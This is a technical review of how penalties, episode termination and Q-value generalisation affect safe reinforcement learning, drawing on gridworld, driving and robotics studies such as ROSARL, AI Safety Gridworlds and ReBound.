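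If the same action in the same state leads to an accident only by chance, the target is $-r$ with probability $p$ and an ordinary value otherwise, so its variance is again about $pr^2$. With $r = 10^{10}$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one accident lowers the estimate by a billion, although the correct reduction is 10. If the agent keeps taking the action, each uneventful attempt removes a tenth of the error, and after about 200 attempts the accident has almost no effect on the estimate. If the agent has an alternative, it will avoid the action and the estimate will stay near minus one billion. A learning rate that shrinks over time can average out these errors, but only over many billions of attempts.

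The wait of $1/p$ episodes also applies to Q-learning and any other method that learns about accidents only by having them. But $p$ is the accident probability of the policy in use, and an untrained policy crashes far more often than a trained one. An off-policy method can keep learning from those early crashes, and a simulator can start episodes just before a dangerous moment. The bound is therefore strongest for accidents that are rare under every policy, and for checking that a finished policy meets the target.

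Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on the reward. In their design, the learned part of the driving system chooses a target speed, a position in the lane and which cars to let through. A planner with no learned parts then finds a path under fixed rules that forbid leaving the road or coming close to another car's predicted position. This removes the need for a huge penalty, but only because the designers specify the hazards themselves.

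### The case for reward alone

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) defend the opposite position. They argue that adding a cost and a constraint only gives the designer a second signal to get right, and that a better reward would suffice. In a later poster (2024), they answer "Yes!" to the question of whether a scalar reward is enough to solve tasks safely.

Their method replaces the reward for entering a hazard with what they call the minmax penalty:

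$$\bar R_{\min} = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}\Big\}.$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. The diameter, $D$, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability, $\kappa$, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of policies, there is a state in which their chances of ending safely differ most, and $\kappa$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that $\kappa$ is 1 when every action has only one possible result, and it approaches 0 as outcomes become more random.

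By the theorem, any reward for failure below $\bar R_{\min}$ makes the best policy minimise the probability of failure, whatever the task's other rewards. This holds if there is no discounting, every hazard ends the episode and the controllability $\kappa$ is above 0. The formula is useful only if we calculate $\kappa$ without pairs of policies that have equal risk. On a grid with two equally safe routes to the goal, for example, including such a pair would make $\kappa$ zero and the penalty infinite.

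The theorem also states that any milder penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which is too strong. Take the corridor with reliable moves, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and $-0.1$ for every move that reaches neither the goal nor the water. The diameter is 9 and the controllability is 1, so the minmax penalty is $-1.1 \times 9 = -9.9$. Even with no penalty for stepping into the water, a robot in cell 1 earns 0 by doing so and 0.2 by walking to the goal. The minmax penalty is better understood as large enough in general, since many tasks need a much smaller one.

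An agent cannot easily measure $D$ or $\kappa$, so the practical algorithm uses the agent's value estimates instead. It records the lowest and highest state values the agent has estimated, and whenever the agent fails, it replaces the reward with the lowest minus the highest. This assumes that $\kappa$ is 1. If the environment is slippery, failures lower the values of states where the agent can't reliably stay safe, which makes the next penalty larger. The recorded extremes never move back, so one bad early estimate can inflate the penalty permanently. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as one that works with any base algorithm and adds nothing to tune.

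The experiments in *ROSARL* begin with a small grid containing lava, where a random move replaces the agent's chosen move a quarter of the time. With fixed penalties between 0 and 5, tabular Q-learning produced unsafe policies when the penalty was small and learned more slowly when it was large. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the floor more slippery, the algorithm learned a larger penalty, but failures still became more common because the agent starts next to the lava.

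The main test used a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which a simulated robot drives to a goal among obstacles and any collision ends the episode. One baseline was TRPO, a policy-gradient method. The other two were methods that constrain a separate cost, with the limit set to zero. All three still collided often. TRPO with the learned penalty collided far less but earned less reward. This is good evidence that a well-chosen penalty can outperform a poorly enforced constraint. It is weaker evidence that agents can learn where danger lies from reward alone, because the robot's sensors already measured its distance to the objects around it, and it only had to learn from the penalty what those measurements meant.

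*ROSARL* doesn't answer the argument about rare accidents, and its formula leads to the same conclusion. If two driving policies differ in accident probability by $10^{-9}$, then $\kappa$ is at most $10^{-9}$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a diameter of 250 steps, the minmax penalty is at least $2.5 \times 10^{11}$. The practical algorithm would start far below this. If the estimated values ranged from −1 to 1, it would set a penalty of 2, so a one-in-a-billion risk would lower the expected return by only two billionths of a point. It could raise the penalty only after accidents, which would be a billion episodes apart. The experiments show that the rule works for hazards the agent meets often.

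### Ending the episode as a hidden penalty or reward

The number a designer writes into the reward is not always the whole penalty. If failure ends the episode, the agent also loses everything it would have received afterwards. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, study this with model racing cars, which hit a wall, reverse under the control of a separate program and drive on. Standard training treats each collision as the end of the episode. Compared with the true value of continuing, this changes the value of an action by

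$$Q^{\text{continuing}} - Q^{\text{ending}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau_c+\tau_{\text{res}}}\,V(s_{\text{rec}})\big],$$

where $\tau_c$ is the number of steps up to and including the collision, $\tau_{\text{res}}$ is the number of steps the recovery takes and $V(s_{\text{rec}})$ is the value of the state from which the car drives on.

Honda and colleagues call the difference a hidden collision penalty. Suppose a car earns 1 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$, so driving on is worth 100. Suppose also that its next action causes a collision and that recovery takes 38 steps, which is the average in one of their simulations. Ending the episode then removes about 68 in value. A faster recovery makes the hidden penalty larger, because the agent loses more when the episode ends.

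Whether termination hurts or helps the agent depends on the rewards it would otherwise receive. If the agent instead receives −1 per step, continuing is worth −100, and ending the episode spares it a loss of about 68. Termination is then a hidden reward for failure. A robot that expects −1 per step indefinitely does better to take a penalty of 50 that ends the episode. This does not happen in the cliff walk, because a fall sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode.

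The threshold of Thomas and colleagues includes the same effect. With rewards between 0.9 and 1 and $H = 10$, the required $C$ is about −0.89. This is below zero, so the loss of future reward is enough without a penalty. With rewards between −1 and 0, $C$ has to exceed 1.11 per step, because the hazard has to be worse than getting the lowest reward at every step outside it.

Many standard robot tasks give a constant bonus for every step the robot stays upright, so a robot that falls loses future bonuses. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from three of their tasks so that the task reward would not already encode safety. The reward at the moment of failure also varies between tasks. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists a penalty of 1 for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah and a reward of 0 for the four-legged Go1. Another robot, Ant, still receives its bonus of 1 on the step that ends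 the episode, minus small penalties for movement and contact. Results from agents trained "with a penalty at failure" are therefore hard to compare across tasks unless we know what the agent loses or avoids when the episode ends.

Honda and colleagues also found that the hidden penalty can distort learned values close to a collision. They compared two networks on the same data from 3,456 simulated drives. When collisions ended the episode, the correct return fell almost to zero just before impact, but the network's estimates were flatter and missed the drop. When driving continued after recovery, the correct return fell by only about a third, and the network's estimates followed it more closely. Learned values near a hazard can therefore also become too flat when a penalty makes the correct values drop too steeply for a network to fit. These networks were very small, with two layers of 32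 units, so a larger one might have fitted the drop.

Replacing the hidden penalty with the actual loss from recovery, and stabilising the estimates, reduced the share of test drives ending in a collision from 70 to 3 percent on one simulated track. On two others it fell from 87 to 30 percent and from 73 to 33 percent. With the corrected values but no stabilisation, the cars still collided in 50 to 97 percent of drives. Treating recovery as instantaneous, which makes the penalty for a collision too small, led to a collision in every test drive.

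### A penalty of 1 against a penalty of 1,000

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) directly compares a small penalty with a large one. Its baselines used soft actor-critic, an off-policy method for continuous actions, and subtracted either 1 or 1,000 from the reward for every step outside the safe region. In one task, a vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, although its lane extends only 1.8 metres from the centre. In the other, a drone flies a vertical loop whose top is above a 3-metre ceiling. Yun and colleagues trained ten policies per method and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes.

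| Task and penalty per unsafe step | Episodes with no violation | Worst violation | Typical tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 1 | 1.8% | 8.12 m | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle, 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 1.11 m |
| Drone, 1 | 47.3% | 0.62 m | 1.00 m |
| Drone, 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.004 m | 1.14 m |

The small penalty failed in the vehicle task because the task reward outweighed it. At the widest point of the path, a vehicle that stops at the edge of its lane is 0.7 metres off target, and the task reward subtracts about 7.6 points per step for this. The penalty for leaving the lane is 1 point. The agent did what the reward favoured, so its violations don't show that it failed to learn where the lane ended.

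The large penalty kept the vehicle in its lane but made it overcautious. Yun and colleagues' proposed method, which uses a model of the vehicle's motion to correct every action, was also safe in all episodes and had a tracking error of only 0.53 metres. Only two penalties were tested, and an intermediate one might have come closer to that result. Two methods that constrained a separate cost to zero did worse than the large penalty. They were safe in 30 and 64 percent of vehicle episodes and in 59 and 70 percent of drone episodes.

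In both tasks, the path leads into the unsafe region, so the agent meets the penalty constantly and accidents are not rare. The tests also could not detect rare accidents. After ten thousand episodes without a failure, the average failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence, which is 300,000 times the target of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

### What one reward cannot express

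A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on the agent's history. Some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, whatever its size. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that such tasks exist whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole episodes.

One example has two states with the same two actions in each, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. If both ways of doing this are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states, so choosing the same action twice is also optimal. A similar problem arises on a grid if the task is to pick any direction and always move that way. Another kind of counterexample, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses, requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches, where no reward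 can make a difference.

Avoiding a hazard has none of these features. Whether a step enters the water depends only on that step, and the right action in one cell doesn't depend on the action taken in another. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. A policy that reaches the goal by a dry route is one such policy.

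A reward can express even unusual kinds of caution. Abel and colleagues used a small grid with a fire, where 35 percent of moves slip sideways. They wanted the agent, when next to the fire, to move at right angles to its intended direction and rely on slips to make progress. The usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire didn't quite produce this behaviour. A reward computed for the purpose did, and Q-learning learned the policy quickly. But computing this reward required full knowledge of the grid, and the theory deliberately ignores how a reward affects the course of learning, so it addresses whether a reward can contain the information but not whether an agent will learn it in time.

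The limits do apply to stricter ideas of safety. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including imperfect ones, because training rarely finds the best policy. They prove that, under this requirement, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it can't express "minimise failures first, then maximise reward", or "maximise reward among policies that keep failures below a limit". It also can't express a general aversion to risk, such as preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Nor can it express typical requirements about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to the start.

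For example, suppose one policy never fails and earns 0.2 per episode, while another fails once in 100 episodes and earns 0.8 before penalties. With a penalty of 50 per failure, the second scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and ranks higher, although a safety-first rule would prefer the first. A penalty above 60 corrects the order. If the second policy fails only once in 10,000 episodes, the penalty must exceed 6,000. If the difference in failure rates can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty ranks every pair correctly.

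## Gridworld experiments on Q-values near hazards

A reward can make a dry route to the goal the best policy, but an agent still has to find that route by trial and error. In the island gridworld, Leike and colleagues' agents learned to reach the goal, while Mani and colleagues' DQN stayed near the start with flattened Q-values. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this.

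### Four layouts and an extra input

Mani and colleagues use four layouts, each with its own start, goal and arrangement of water. The DQN receives an image of the whole grid, and the robot moves reliably. Entering the water brings a heavy penalty and ends the episode, while only the goal gives a positive reward. If the robot reaches neither, the episode stops after 100 steps.

They trained one DQN on the image alone and gave another the Manhattan distance to the nearest water as an extra input. During training they tracked the return, the Q-values and the number of visits to each cell. Both agents explored at first. The agent given the distance went on to cover more of the island and converged to an optimal policy. The image-only agent soon began to move back and forth near the start, the closest it could come to standing still, since it had no action for staying in place. Its average return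 stayed low, and it did not reach the goal consistently, though it may have done so occasionally or in one of the layouts.

The distance adds no information to the image, because a short program could compute it by locating the robot and the nearest water cell and counting the steps between them. The image-only DQN therefore received all the information it needed but failed to learn how to use it.

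The distance does make it easier to generalise from a failure. Every step into the water starts from a cell at distance 1, so after a few failures the network can lower its values wherever that input is 1, in all four layouts, without changing its values for other cells. Without the distance, it has to learn from the images that every failure started with the robot next to water. Two images of the same layout differ only in the robot's position, so the images for a shore cell and an inland cell are almost the same, and lowering an untrained network's value for one probably lowers its value for the other too.

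The distance doesn't show which direction the water is in, though, so this DQN also gave low values to safe moves from shore cells. It was too cautious on the shore but not inland, so it could keep exploring. The extra input may have helped mainly by limiting how far the effect of each failure spread.

They also trained two DQN variants that model uncertainty. C51 predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of only the average, so it can distinguish a certain 0 from an even chance of +1 and −1. Bootstrapped DQN keeps several value estimates trained on different samples of the agent's experience, and explores by following one of them at a time. Either could have helped find the cause. For example, if Bootstrapped DQN had left the start and reached the goal from the image alone, poor exploration would be the likely cause. But the written results cover only the standard DQN.

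### How failures can lower every value

A network can give every cell a low value without having learned anything about individual cells. Imagine a network so crude that it outputs the same number $c$ for every cell and action. Training on squared error moves $c$ towards the average target. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the sampled transitions end in the water with a penalty of $P$, the rest are ordinary moves without reward, and the agent has not yet found the goal. Then $c$ settles where

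$$c = -fP + (1-f)\,\gamma c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{-fP}{1-\gamma(1-f)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c$ is $-0.84P$ if one in 20 transitions is a failure, $-0.50P$ if one in 100 is, and $-0.09P$ if one in 1,000 is. The values fall so far because the target for every dry move includes the network's low estimate for the next cell. A real DQN is less crude than this, but it may behave similarly early in training if its input images are nearly identical.

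By the same formula, $c$ should fall towards 0 once the agent stops failing, because new experience replaces the old failures in the replay buffer and $f$ falls towards 0. Zero is also the correct return for an agent that moves back and forth until time runs out. "Uniformly low" values could therefore be far below zero or close to it. If they stay far below zero, the network overestimates danger, as Mani and colleagues believe. If they hover around zero, they are low only compared with those of an agent that collects the goal reward, and they correctly predict the return of an agent that keeps moving back and forth. In both cases, they are wrong as estimates of the best policy's return.

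### The original island

*AI Safety Gridworlds* uses a single layout, which *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) describes as an 8-by-6 grid. Leike and colleagues trained two agents on it, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow is a DQN with several improvements, one of which is that it predicts a distribution of returns, as C51 does. A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts a policy directly and also learns state values. Both agents received the grid as a matrix of numbers and did not use the separate reading of the distance to the water, because neither algorithm had a way to use it. They are therefore best compared with the DQN that received only the image.

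| | Leike and colleagues | Mani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layouts | One | Four, drawn at random |
| Reward for an ordinary move | −1 | None |
| Reward for the goal | +50 | Positive, size not stated |
| Time limit | 100 steps | 100 steps |
| Exploration | Rainbow: from 100% to 1% random moves over 900,000 steps | Schedule not stated |
| Runs | 20, with the worst 5 discarded | Number not stated |
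| Outcome without using the distance | Both agents solved the island | DQN dithered near the start |

Leike and colleagues say their agents failed more than 100 times, but the true number is probably much higher. A million steps contain at least 10,000 episodes, and Rainbow moved almost at random for the first tens of thousands of steps.

Neither group varied the features in the table one at a time, so any explanation of the different outcomes is an inference. The reward for ordinary moves is the most promising candidate. In the four-layout version, dithering earns 0, which is better than any failure. Suppose an agent can't yet tell which moves are safe, and heading out gives it a probability $p$ of reaching a goal worth $R$ and otherwise ends in the water. Ignoring discounting, heading out beats dithering only if

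$$pR - (1-p)P > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{P}{P+R}.$$

The agent needs better than even odds if the penalty is as large as the goal reward, and odds of more than 91 percent if the penalty is ten times as large.

When every move earns −1, failure has an advantage because it ends the episode early. If the penalty for failure is 50, an agent that walks straight into the water on its tenth move earns −60, while one that wanders until time runs out earns −100. With the discount factor of 0.99 that both agents used, the totals are about −55 and −63, so failing early still scores better. The −1 per move also affects exploration. Each time the agent repeats a move without progress, its estimate for that move falls, and moves it has tried less often start to look better. When ordinary moves carry no penalty, only random exploration can get the agent out of a loop.

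Rainbow's exploration schedule implies about 455,000 random moves over the million steps. The 48 cells have at most 192 pairs of cell and action, so the average pair would get more than 2,000 random tries, though very unevenly spread. The replay buffer held 10,000 transitions, so it discarded the first failures while the agent was still choosing 99 percent of its moves at random. Both the amount of random exploration and the small buffer should weaken primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's earliest experience. Mani and colleagues attribute their agent's caution to this bias.

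The discarded runs complicate the comparison. Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 random seeds and removed the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C sometimes stopped varying its actions too early. An agent that settles into a loop near the start would produce this kind of bad run, so up to five of every 20 runs could have failed in the way Mani and colleagues describe without appearing in the published curves. Leike and colleagues also report that even these small grids needed a lot of tuning, so other settings might have produced more such runs.

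### Memorising a single layout

The single layout also made the task easier. The water never moves, so the network can learn which positions are bad without detecting the water in its input. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* points out that, on the original island, moving away from the goal coincides with reaching the water, which simplifies the task further. An agent that has only learned to approach the goal therefore also moves away from the water. If its values rose with distance from the water, the goal could be the reason, as in the corridor with reliable moves.

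Leike and colleagues tested the effect of a changed layout in a different gridworld, where the agent crosses a lava lake by a bridge. They trained both agents on one layout and tested them on others with the bridge shifted by one cell. Average test returns were −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Avoiding lava in training had not taught them to recognise it elsewhere. An agent that always sees lava in the same cells can learn to avoid those cells without connecting the symbol for lava with the penalty. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* also reports that agents that perform perfectly in their training environments can still fail dangerously in new ones. In its gridworld, simple changes such as using an ensemble of networks reduced these failures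 considerably.

Success on the original island is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned where danger lies. It does show that a penalty at the water, together with the other rewards, can produce safe behaviour even when the agent isn't given its distance from the water. The four-layout version is a better test of representation, but no one tested its agents on a fifth layout, so even the graded values of the DQN that was given the distance were measured only on islands it had trained on.

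### Values that are uniform but high

Flattened Q-values can also be too high. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) trained agents on FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no penalty for falling into a hole. The training allowed no falls. One version collected experience with a hand-written policy that never steps into a hole, and the other used a fixed set of safe episodes.

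Ordinary Q-learning, trained on the same safe experience, learned values that Lim and colleagues describe as relatively uniform and overestimated near the holes. Actions that lead into a hole kept their starting value of 0 because the agent never tried them. The FrozenLake agent's experience included many goals and no failures, so neither its rewards nor its transitions contained any sign of danger. The island DQN's flat values came from the opposite experience of many penalised failures and few goals.

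The FrozenLake agent could still avoid the holes. Every safe move that leads towards the goal has a positive value, which is higher than the 0 of an untried step into a hole. This works only because the task has no negative rewards. In the cliff walk, every move gives −1, so an agent trained only on safe experience would learn negative values for the safe moves and leave the untried step over the edge at 0. If it acted greedily, it would walk off the cliff.

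Lim and colleagues' own method changes the target of Q-learning. In place of the maximum over next actions it uses

$$r + \gamma\lambda \ln \sum_{a'} \tilde\pi_b(a'\mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a')/\lambda},$$

where $\tilde\pi_b(a'\mid s')$ is, up to a small correction, the probability that the safe policy takes action $a'$ in the next state. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how strongly the target depends on that policy. An action that the safe policy rarely takes then contributes little, even if its estimated value is high. Suppose the safe policy takes an action worth 0 in 90 percent of cases and an action worth 1 in the other 10 percent. Before discounting, ordinary Q-learning passes back the maximum, 1, while the new target with $\lambda = 1$ passes back only 0.16.

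The learned values rose smoothly along safe paths to the goal and were lower near the holes. On average over five runs, the new method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning. Both ended up better than the policy that collected the experience.

It is less clear that the ordinary values were too high. If moves are reliable and $\gamma = 0.99$, the best action is worth about 0.95 at the start, six moves from the goal, and 1 in the cell next to the goal. Correct values for the best moves are therefore almost uniform, even beside a hole. The new target can never exceed the maximum it replaces, so with the same rewards its values should be lower whether or not the ordinary values were correct. On FrozenLake, Lim and colleagues compared the two sets of values with each other but not with actual returns.

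They did make that comparison in a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Some of the established methods they tested there gave nearly constant Q-values, although the reward was 1 per step with no penalty. Experience that covers too few situations or actions can therefore flatten Q-values even without early failures.

### A collision penalty that made no difference

*Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) compared rewards with and without a penalty in Crossroad, a game where the agent has to cross a road with seven moving cars and a collision ends the game. One DQN received 1 for crossing and 0 otherwise. A second received the same rewards, plus −1 for a collision. The penalty did not improve learning.

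The two rewards give the agent almost the same objective, so this result is not good evidence that a penalty teaches an agent nothing about danger. Suppose every episode ends in a crossing or a collision, and rewards are not discounted. An agent that crosses with probability $p$ has an expected return of $p$ under the first reward and $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ under the second, so both rewards rank all policies identically. Because a collision already ends the agent's chance of crossing, the extra −1 matters only if the agent can stall or if the penalty changes the course of learning.

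The standard DQN also learned very little in Crossroad. In the main experiment, which included the collision penalty, its best score in 25,000 episodes was −0.8, while an agent moving at random scored −1, so the DQN still collided in at least 80 percent of episodes. In the island experiment, by contrast, it avoided the hazard but gave up the goal.

The more useful comparison in the same study concerns exploration. Nikonova and colleagues wrote rules that flag a move as unsafe if it would hit a nearby car. In one version, the rules replaced unsafe moves only when the agent was choosing at random, and left its greedy choices alone. This agent reached the maximum score of 1 with the same network, inputs, settings and penalty as the standard DQN. The network could therefore learn to cross safely once it had better experience to learn from.

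On timing, this is cleaner evidence than the island experiment because the successful agent got no extra input, though it still depended on the designers' knowledge of the hazards. In a small follow-up with tabular Q-learning, Nikonova and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a simple classifier trained to label states as safe or unsafe, combined with a model that predicted the next state, and got almost identical results. The researchers did not examine Q-values in any of these tests, so the study shows that the agent could learn safe behaviour but not how it represented danger.

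### Crossing a hazard for no reward

An agent may also stay away from a hazard because it has never found a reason to pass it. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) studied a gridworld where several agents have to get past laser beams to reach an exit. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass. If it walks into a beam of another colour, it dies, the team receives a reward of −1 and the episode ends. The team receives 1 when an agent collects a gem or reaches the exit. It receives nothing when an agent gets past a beam, although the agents can't finish without doing so.

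Molinghen and Lenaerts tested five methods for training teams of agents on a map with four agents and three lasers, running each method 16 times. Two of the methods, MASER and HAVEN, search for useful intermediate goals and reward the agents for reaching them. Neither did better than VDN, a standard method that earlier work had found unable to complete this map. The researchers suspect that both methods can identify an intermediate goal only if it already leads to reward. When they removed the unrewarded step from the task, both methods completed it easily.

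In a second experiment, on a map with two lasers, the researchers added a reward the first time each agent crossed each beam. They designed the reward so that the best policy stayed the same. With this reward, VDN learned a good policy much faster. They then delayed the extra reward by up to four steps. Over 30 runs, the agents did better with shorter delays, even though the number of rewards was the same.

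The penalty for touching a beam did not change in this experiment. The agents improved because they learned sooner that getting past the beam was worthwhile. On the island, the way to the goal may also lead along the shore, where an agent first learns that it can fall in. It may avoid the shore because a reward is missing further on, not because it misjudges the danger. The comparison is limited because the laser task requires several agents to coordinate, which is difficult in itself, and because the study measured how often agents reached the exit, not their Q-values beside the beams.

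Molinghen and Lenaerts also show that the number of rewards is a poor measure of difficulty. They started with a small map in which three of 101 transitions gave a reward, then blocked up to four unrewarded transitions. This raised the share of rewarded transitions, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often. Similarly, each of the two islands has only one rewarding event, reaching the goal, but dithering does the agent no harm on one island and great harm on the other.

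### Separating representation from exploration

The two agents in the island experiment differ in experience as well as input, because the DQN with the distance explored further and reached the goal. Its better values could come from a better representation, the goal rewards it collected, or both. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could train the image-only network on the other agent's experience. If its values were still flat, the network would have trouble recognizing danger from the image, whereas accurate values would mean that the original problem was the experience it had gathered.

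Another check would be to train a tabular agent, which would need at most 768 table entries if the four layouts were as large as the original island. With a table, a failure on the shore could not lower the values of cells inland. If the tabular agent also ended up dithering, shared network parameters could not be the cause, and the exploration schedule or the lack of a penalty for ordinary moves would be a more likely explanation.

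Mani and colleagues don't state the size of the penalty on the island or report results for different sizes. Testing several penalties, including zero, would show whether the agent becomes more cautious as the penalty grows. Adding a reward of −1 per move to the four-layout version would test the most obvious difference from the original. Giving the agent an extra input unrelated to the water, such as the distance to the goal, would show whether the distance to the water helps because it concerns danger or because any compact description of the robot's position makes learning easier.

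Another useful check would be to compare the learned Q-values with the correct ones, which are easy to calculate exactly for four small grids with reliable moves. The comparison would show whether the DQN underestimated all moves equally or also ranked steps into the water above safe ones. A uniform error leaves the best action in every cell unchanged, so it can't by itself explain why the agent went back and forth instead of heading for the goal.

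## Training experiments: failures too common early and too rare later

Failures are common early in training and rare later. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play Pong and barred its paddle from a zone at the bottom of the screen. Early on, the agent tried to enter the zone in about one observation in 166. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and the rate fell to about one in 100,000. If a DQN drew batches of 32 transitions from this experience, about one batch in five would contain a failure at first, and about one in 3,000 later.

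While failures are common, they may lower the estimated values of safe states. Mani and colleagues explain the island DQN's flattened Q-values this way. Once failures are rare, the network may lose what it learned about the hazard, and the agent may enter it again.

### How one failure lowers other values

A network that outputs a single number for every cell cannot distinguish any two moves. Suppose a slightly better one adds an individual term to the shared one:

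$$Q(s,a) = w + u_{s,a}.$$

All state-action pairs share $w$, but each pair has its own $u_{s,a}$. Both terms start at 0, and each update changes $w$ and the updated pair's $u_{s,a}$ by the learning rate times the error. The robot steps into the water and receives a penalty of 1. The target is −1 and the estimate is 0, so with a learning rate of 0.1 both terms fall by 0.1. The failed pair now has a value of −0.2, and every other pair has a value of −0.1, although the agent has learned nothing about them.

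If the DQN keeps drawing this failure from its replay buffer, the two terms fall together until each is −0.5 and their sum is −1. This leaves every other pair at −0.5. Failures in different places lower the remaining pairs further. After repeated updates on $k$ different failed pairs, all the others settle at $-k/(k+1)$. With nine failed pairs, the failed moves have a value of −1 and all other moves −0.9, so the Q-values are almost equal.

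Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived the general rule. For a small learning rate $\eta$, an update changes the value of any pair $(\bar s,\bar a)$ to approximately

$$Q(\bar s,\bar a) + \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[\,k(\bar s,\bar a,s,a)\,\delta(s,a)\,\big].$$

Here $\rho$ gives how often each pair occurs in the replay buffer, and $\delta(s,a)$ is the expected target for a pair minus its current estimate. The kernel $k$ measures how strongly an update on one pair changes the value of another. It is the inner product of the two values' gradients with respect to the network's parameters. In a table, $k$ is 1 for a pair with itself and 0 otherwise. In the example, it is 2 for a pair with itself and 1 for any other, which gives the changes of −0.2 and −0.1. When there are many early failures, they have more weight in $\rho$,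 and a kernel with large values between different pairs spreads their effect to the values of other pairs.

Achiam and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence if the kernel stays fixed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, updates to all other pairs, weighted by how often those pairs occur in the buffer, may together have at most 0.5 percent as much influence on a pair's value as the pair's own updates. They call this condition extremely restrictive. The example violates it, as would almost any useful network, but a network that violates it can still learn well.

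The formula is only an approximation for a real DQN, whose kernel changes during training and whose targets come from a frozen copy of the network. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) notes that such analysis normally rests on assumptions that do not fit reinforcement learning. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) applies the formula to DQN training and, for Q-values that go wrong, compares the actual updates with those of ordinary Q-learning. It also points out that a network whose kernel keeps pairs separate generalises less and loses much of its advantage in large state spaces.

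Achiam and colleagues describe a feedback loop that keeps raising value estimates. The network overestimates the values of untried actions, the maximum in the target selects them, and the raised targets push the estimates up again. A similar downward loop is less likely. Because the target uses the maximum, a failure lowers the values of earlier states only if it lowers the values of all the actions in a state together, as the shared term does in the example. Even then, the values cannot fall below −1, so the error is limited and does lasting harm only if nothing corrects it.

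### Why the correction may not arrive

Before the agent has found the goal, the expected return from moving safely between dry cells is 0. The DQN, however, computes the target for a dry move from its own estimate of the next state. If its estimates for the move and the next state are both −0.5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is −0.495. The error is then 0.005, whereas a target of 0 would give an error of 0.5, so the correction is 100 times weaker. Reaching a goal with a reward of 1 would produce an error of 1.5 and raise all other values by 0.15 in a single update. An agent that finds the goal soon can therefore reverse much of the underestimation.

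Suppose the agent instead goes back and forth between two cells for a long time, and the failure has left the buffer. Each update slightly raises the estimated value of one of the two repeated moves, along with the shared term.

| Stage | Failed move | Two repeated moves | Untried moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update on the failure | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Many updates on the failure | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
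| Long repetition of two safe moves | −0.67 | 0 | −0.17 |

The values of the repeated moves recover completely, while those of the untried moves rise only through the shared term. A greedy agent now prefers to stay in its loop, whereas it had no such preference when all its safe moves were equally undervalued. Keeping the failure in the buffer would widen the gap, with untried moves valued at −0.25.

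Random exploration is of limited help. When the agent steps out of the loop and back in, the move back has a target of 0, so its value recovers towards 0. These corrections can spread outwards from the loop, but they only raise values to 0, which is no better than staying in the loop. The agent still has to reach the goal before it can learn to prefer going there.

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes a similar failure to correct mistakes in human and organisational learning, and names it the hot stove effect. People who repeat what has worked and avoid what has not will stop trying an option that at first seemed worse than it is, so they never discover their mistake. They do discover the opposite mistake, because they keep trying an option that at first seemed better than it is.

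Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even when a bad first impression only reduces the number of further attempts. In his example, an option's payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive and once more if it was negative. The learner's final average is −0.141 in expectation and below zero 59 percent of the time. A first average of −1 rises only to −2/3 on average, because one new payoff changes it little, while a first average of +1 falls to 1/6 after ten.

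The result also applies to a learner that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payoff, as Q-learning does with a constant learning rate. In the example, the bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so a larger penalty could increase the bias for an action that fails only sometimes. The bias shrinks with more samples, but an agent that explores little may take a long time to collect enough of them.

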